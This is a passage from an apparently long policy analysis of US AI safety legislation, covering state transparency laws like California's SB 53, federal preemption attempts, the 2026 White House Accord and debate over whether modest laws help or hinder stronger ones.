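Each additional state law costs less to comply with if its requirements are similar to those of earlier laws. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and New York accepts a system card (the report a developer usually publishes with a new model) in place of a separate document. Suppose the first law costs a company $2 million a year and each similar one adds a fifth of that. Three laws would cost $2.8 million a year. Fifty would cost $21.6 million, or about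 4 per cent of revenue for a company at the threshold, which is no longer negligible. Laws that contradicted each other could cost far more. Winter and Bullock support state transparency rules only if the states harmonise them.

There are three such laws so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes them as a de facto national standard. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which suggests they find the cost acceptable.

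Their support does not show that the law is cheap for everyone. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) cites the economist George Stigler's theory that regulation often serves the companies it regulates, because they have more at stake than the public and work harder to influence the rules. Large developers might welcome a fixed cost that their smaller rivals would struggle to pay. The revenue threshold makes this unlikely for now, since it exempts those rivals from most of the duties. This would be a more serious concern if states lowered the threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will advise the legislature on which developers the law should cover.

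### Costs and evidence for each measure

The last column gives a rough judgement of how well the evidence supports each measure.

| Measure | Known or estimated cost | Main uncertain cost | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | £27m for the first round of Britain's Alignment Project | Faster sales of AI that is still dangerous | Good for failures that researchers can score, weak for work that people can't check |
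| Shared infrastructure | £66m for Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025/26, and $2.5m to plan CalCompute | Running the computers, and help for people making AI more capable | Moderate: public testers have found flaws that companies then fixed |
| Transparency | About $2m a year for California's Department of Justice, under a draft of SB 53 | Duties that grow or conflict between states | Weak so far: California's first incident summary is not due until 2027 |
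| Audits | €0.1m to €0.4m per model according to The Future Society, and perhaps €0.85m for a deeper assessment | Delayed releases, leaks and experts' time | Moderate for exposing gaps in a company's reasoning, weak for preventing harm |
| Red teaming | Part of the €0.4m to €0.6m per model for extra internal tests | Experts' time, and tests that reach real systems | Strong for finding flaws, weak for showing that a model is safe |

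## Do the agreed measures become law, and do they help or hinder stronger ones?

A measure can be inexpensive, popular and justified for several separate reasons and still fail to become law. California's legislature passed a bill on frontier AI in 2024 and another in 2025, both by large majorities. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, and signed the second, SB 53, which required much less of developers.

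### The veto and the bill that followed

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models they directly controlled caused harm. Developers would also have needed a way to switch those models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, told KQED that people could support it without believing that AI might wake up and kill everyone. AI could also help hackers or foreign states take down critical infrastructure.

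*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that the technology industry lobbied intensely against California's AI safety bill. OpenAI and other critics said they would prefer that Congress regulate AI safety (CalMatters, 2024). Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who wrote the bill, replied that he probably wouldn't have proposed it if Congress had acted. Democrats were divided over the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, opposed it, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. Lawmakers had already removed a proposed Frontier Model Division from the bill, and one supporter said the removal weakened it.

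In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), California Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. According to Legal Dive, he accepted that California might have to act alone but wanted its rules to rest on evidence.

SB 53 also covers only very large models, so that limit can hardly have been the decisive objection. The bills differed much more in the burden they put on developers. SB 53 doesn't require a way to switch models off, and Senator Scott Wiener's office presented it as putting companies' voluntary commitments into law.

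| Bill | First Senate vote | Assembly vote | Final Senate vote | Governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | 32–1 | 49–15 | 29–9 | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025) | 37–0 | 59–7 | 29–8 | Signed |

LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) gives the first of these totals, and its *CA SB53* (2025) gives those for SB 53. The other two come from Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, though other records differ by a vote. The final Senate votes were almost identical, so the bills' different outcomes depended mostly on what the governor would sign.

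Republicans were more willing to support SB 53 than SB 1047. In two committee votes on SB 1047, every member listed as a Democrat voted yes and none of the five Republicans voted, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) and a second Open States record. Two of those Republicans, Brian Jones and Diane Dixon, voted for SB 53 at some stage the following year, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). But the Senate's unanimous vote for SB 53 came in May 2025, before Wiener added the duty to publish safety frameworks, and eight senators opposed the final version.

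Lawmakers weakened SB 53 after adding that duty. They removed yearly audits, the attorney general's power to update the definition of covered models, and a requirement to describe safety tests "in specific detail", according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to replace much of it with California's wording.

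### Washington tries to limit the states

Congress could have blocked both laws. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Nearly every senator in both parties was willing to let states keep regulating AI, whatever they thought of the states' laws.

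The Trump administration and some members of Congress have since tried other ways to achieve preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

| Date | Attempt |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones |
| March 2026 | The White House asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
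| June 2026 | Two House members propose a three-year limit on state AI laws |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a statement that state laws give way where they conflict with federal regulation |
| July 2026 | The same two House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law in this way. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's moves is a statute. But pressure can lead a state to change its law even without a statute. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over it, before any court had ruled. EPIC says the new version removes many important safety and testing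 requirements.

The White House also opposed HB 286, a Republican bill in Utah that would have required public safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. A state House committee approved the bill without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

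Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored the June proposal to preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Also in June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze.

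The FRONTIER Act shows how an agreed measure can prevent stronger ones. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are among the measures with the widest support. If Congress passed weak versions of these measures, a state that wanted thorough audits could not add its own requirements.

On 19 November Trahan proposed changing this clause so that states could keep laws stronger than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. The technology industry's main argument for a single standard is that differing state laws raise costs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600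 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the association's economist assumed preemption would cause.

States continued to add rules in 2026. Illinois passed its law requiring yearly audits, and California set up a process for approving AI auditors.

### A voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

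Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection in the one-page document:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

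These commitments closely resemble measures that opposing camps had already endorsed, but companies face no formal penalty for breaking them. Trump called them "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The signatories agreed only that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

In October 2026, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials with 120 days to report on AI's risks and the federal government's role. The report is due around the beginning of February 2027. At its first meeting, the group asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), published by the conservative site RedState.

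When the companies met officials again on 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The milestones don't include publishing the auditor's findings. It is too early to know the accord's effect on safety.

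A voluntary agreement may also be a poor way to slow development. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" their work. Companies that want to slow down together might therefore face less legal risk if a law required it.

### Why majorities are not enough

Politicians may agree with a safety measure but still spend their time on something else. Whittlestone notes in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that their attention moves quickly. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but when the series reached Paris in early 2025, it was called the AI Action Summit, and the US vice president, JD Vance, said there, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

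Whittlestone suggests looking for safety measures that also serve other goals. For example, preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks would help even a government that doubts extreme risks. She also recommends drafting stronger rules in advance, in case an incident suddenly makes politicians interested. She warns against inventing another purpose for a safety policy, because people who discover the real motive may stop trusting its advocates.

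AI had become a higher priority by the American midterm elections of November 2026. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, according to Lau and colleagues. But the question combined two subjects, and a voter angry about a nearby data centre may not care who audits AI models.

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They will still need Republican support in the Senate, where most bills require 60 votes to proceed. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted.

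Organised opposition can also come from within the majority party. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next House speaker, had declined to rule out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Nick Marsh's proposed joint select committee of Congress could face the same resistance. In the Senate, a supporter of a joint committee lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he supports one.

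Even people who want a law disagree about how to enforce it. At a conference on 1 December, Fiefia said Utah lawmakers were considering whether to make audits compulsory, how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies pay their own auditors, and how to do so without expanding government. Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group that produced the $600 billion estimate, wanted lawmakers first to define what an audit would measure. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports disagreement about whether the federal government or the states should be in charge. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. But because Congress hasn't acted, he plans to reintroduce his frontier AI bill in Utah.

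No panellist predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect one, Fiefia was not confident, and Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would go far.

### Does a modest law lead to a stronger one?

Some people who want a global ban on superintelligent AI also support modest laws. A government can't enforce a ban unless it knows who can build such systems, and reporting rules would help it find out. Published tests and protected whistleblowers could reveal a frightening incident early enough for politicians to respond. Once lawmakers have passed one AI safety law, they may find the next one less strange.

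But campaigners who spend a year on a reporting law have a year less to argue for a halt, which matters greatly if they expect superintelligence soon. Politicians may also feel they have dealt with the problem and resist doing more.

Psychologists have studied a similar question in individuals, which is whether people who grant a small request become more willing to grant a larger one. This is called the foot-in-the-door effect. A 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues found mixed results, with some experiments showing the opposite effect. Even a reliable effect in individuals might not apply to a legislature, where members change and lobbyists respond to each new law.

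Research on climate policy is more directly relevant, and its findings are also mixed. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments in which people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a cheaper measure, enrolling households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers made the tax seem less costly and disclosed how little the default would achieve. By contrast, *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (Pahle and colleagues, 2018) uses Germany and California to argue that early policies can remove obstacles to stricter ones. The experiments suggest that supporters of a modest AI law could lower the risk of complacency by being honest about how little it does.

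The record on AI is too short to show whether modest laws help or hinder stronger ones. In California, the stronger bill, SB 1047, came first, and SB 53 may have passed partly because SB 1047 made a disclosure law look moderate. Within a year of SB 53's passage, Illinois required audits. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, though in 2024 it had wanted Congress to act instead of California. This fits the idea that modest laws lead to stronger ones, but more capable models and worrying incidents could also explain it. Colorado, by contrast, replaced a stronger law with a weaker one.

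A law's wording may matter more than its effect on politicians' willingness to go further. If a federal transparency law lets states add stricter rules, advocates can keep pushing for them, but a law that overrides state rules could block that work for years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the proposed federal limit. Someone who wants a halt could therefore reasonably support Trahan's revised bill and oppose the original, although both concern the same measures.

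The choice also depends on how much good the modest law would do by itself. Suppose a campaign values a modest law at 5 and a strong one at 100, and its support would get the modest law passed. Supporting it is worthwhile unless that lowers the chance of the strong law by more than five percentage points. If the modest law is worth only 1, a drop of more than one point makes supporting it a mistake. People who disagree about whether to support a modest law may therefore disagree about the value of transparency as much as about political tactics.

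Winter and Bullock's advice to back modest measures while campaigning for a treaty is most convincing when backing them takes little effort. A group that campaigns for a ban can endorse a bill like SB 53 in an afternoon, and doing so doesn't hurt a stronger bill if none is under consideration. Assigning half the group's staff to the weaker bill for a year would take much more away from its campaign for a ban.

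### Some supporters now want more

Kokotajlo co-wrote the transparency proposals of 2024 and the joint essay of 2025, but he now doubts that such measures are enough. In August 2026 he told Lawfare that incremental reforms were good but "nothing that, like, seriously changes the picture". The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* includes a fictional AI Transparency Act of 2027, after which companies are, in his words, "still in a race".

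Plan A is a recommendation in the form of a story. The United States and China agree to slow down, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the four principles of the deal:

1. Governments prohibit the rapid progress that would come from automating AI research.
2. Companies publish almost everything about that research.
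3. Other companies and countries can catch up with the leaders.
4. If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the computing power built since it began.

The last principle deals with a danger that the slowdown would create. Computing power would keep growing during it, so a new race could go much faster than the old one. To guard against this, each country might hold a switch that could disable the other's new data centres. Or the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war.

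The project expects inspectors to be able to check compliance because about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. It estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks that if it did happen, there would still be about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". On these figures, the chance that it happens and avoids catastrophe is about 4 to 17 per cent, so even its supporters have reason to want other protections.

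The agreement could also easily come too late, by Kokotajlo's own estimate. In the scenario, an American president chooses the deal in 2028 or 2029, but in July 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

He now regrets that nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, since slower American progress would also slow the Chinese developers who build on it. Meanwhile, he supports whistleblower protection, chip tracking and more expertise in government. He would also limit how much computing power companies use for research, for example by reserving 80 per cent of it for customers. Most of these policies are compatible with the measures he agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor, but the limit on research would directly restrict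 development.

Employees of AI companies have also asked for stronger measures. As Kokotajlo described the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 to Lawfare, about a thousand of them said the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other countries. He found the letter very encouraging and said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. People unsure whether a slowdown would ever be necessary could still sign, because the letter asked for the ability to slow development rather than for a slowdown. The White House Accord, which both companies signed two months later, does not give the government this ability.
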